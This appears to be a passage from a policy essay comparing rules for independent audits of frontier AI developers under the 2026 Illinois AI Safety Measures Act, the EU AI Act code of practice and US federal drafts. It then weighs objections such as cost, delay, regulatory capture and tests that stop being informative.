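### The law in Illinois, Europe and Washington

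On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first American law to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. It covers companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Each developer selects and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have relevant expertise and must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest.

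Those rules would not clearly settle whether a firm like Accenture, which is both Anthropic's evaluation partner and a large customer, could audit Anthropic. The Act's definitions don't specify what counts as a financial interest, so the state's attorney general or a court may have to decide. The audit rules also don't require a developer to change auditors after a few years, which Gujarat required even under its old system.

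The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety plans and reporting. The law lists subjects that the plan must cover, including how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it lets the developer set its own danger thresholds, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

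The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. DLA Piper puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, which is about half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

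The law also makes large developers pay fees to the state. The fees are proportional and cover the cost of administering the law, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report from Rewind 93.5. None of the money goes to the auditors, but a legislature that wanted a levy to pay them could collect it in the same way.

In Europe, the code of practice under the AI Act requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Because a shortage of qualified evaluators weakens the evaluation requirement, funders have a reason to train more of them.

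The table compares these rules with a bipartisan draft in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, as DLA Piper describes it.

| | Illinois law | EU code | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Voluntary | Discussion draft |
| Who pays | Developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Who selects | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations |
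| What independence means | No financial interest either way, and no pay tied to results | An evaluator outside the developer | A federal licence and oversight |

Other federal proposals would give the government a larger role. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the developer would no longer choose them. None of these bills is law. Virginia has enacted a law, but it only requires officials to study a system of independent verifiers.

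The Illinois law, the EU code and the Great American AI Act draft all let the developer choose its evaluator, so in that respect they resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Auditors in Illinois may behave better, because AI developers are far more prominent than a textile plant in Surat and the press will read the reports. Illinois could also require each report to state the fee and the hours worked, which would help the state spot fees too low to cover the work, the telltale sign in Gujarat.

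### Objections

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies but a stronger one for small firms, some of which may abandon a product to avoid an audit. Delay could also cost more than the fee. If a regulator takes three weeks to assign an evaluator, a finished model sits idle, and the developer will press for a shorter test. The regulator could avoid this delay by assigning evaluators once a year, before it knows the release dates.

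If a public body chooses the evaluator, the evaluator depends on the government instead of the developer. A government may want a domestic AI company to succeed, or may want to punish one that has criticised it. A public body can also have financial ties to developers. According to Granted AI, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a £27 million fund led by AISI. The fund supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, not tests of OpenAI's models, but AISI does test those models.

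Public budgets also change with governments. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if it did most of the work and then lost its funding. Having several evaluators with different sources of income would reduce that risk. Random assignment would also reduce favouritism, because an official who controls the list of qualified evaluators couldn't choose which of them evaluates a particular model. But the official could still bar a critical evaluator from the list, so evaluators need a right of appeal.

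Industry can also weaken an audit requirement before it takes effect. New York's legislature passed one in its RAISE Act, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations that companies heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Audits can become a box-ticking exercise even with a strong regulator. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before it collapsed. The United States then restricted such consulting and created a body to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following procedures without looking for deeper problems. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company held every meeting its safety plan required without checking whether the tests discussed there were any good. To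 help prevent this, a regulator could reserve part of each audit for questions the auditor chooses and doesn't announce beforehand.

Finally, a law can keep a test in use after it has stopped being informative. FrontierMath went from nearly impossible to nearly saturated in nineteen months, which is less time than many legislatures need to amend a law. A law's definition of which models it covers can also go out of date. Illinois uses a threshold based on the computing power used in training, including later fine-tuning. The threshold doesn't count the computing a model uses each time it runs, which developers can now increase to improve its answers. Legislators can avoid part of this problem if they specify in the law the question a test must answer, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and let evaluators replace the test as models improve.
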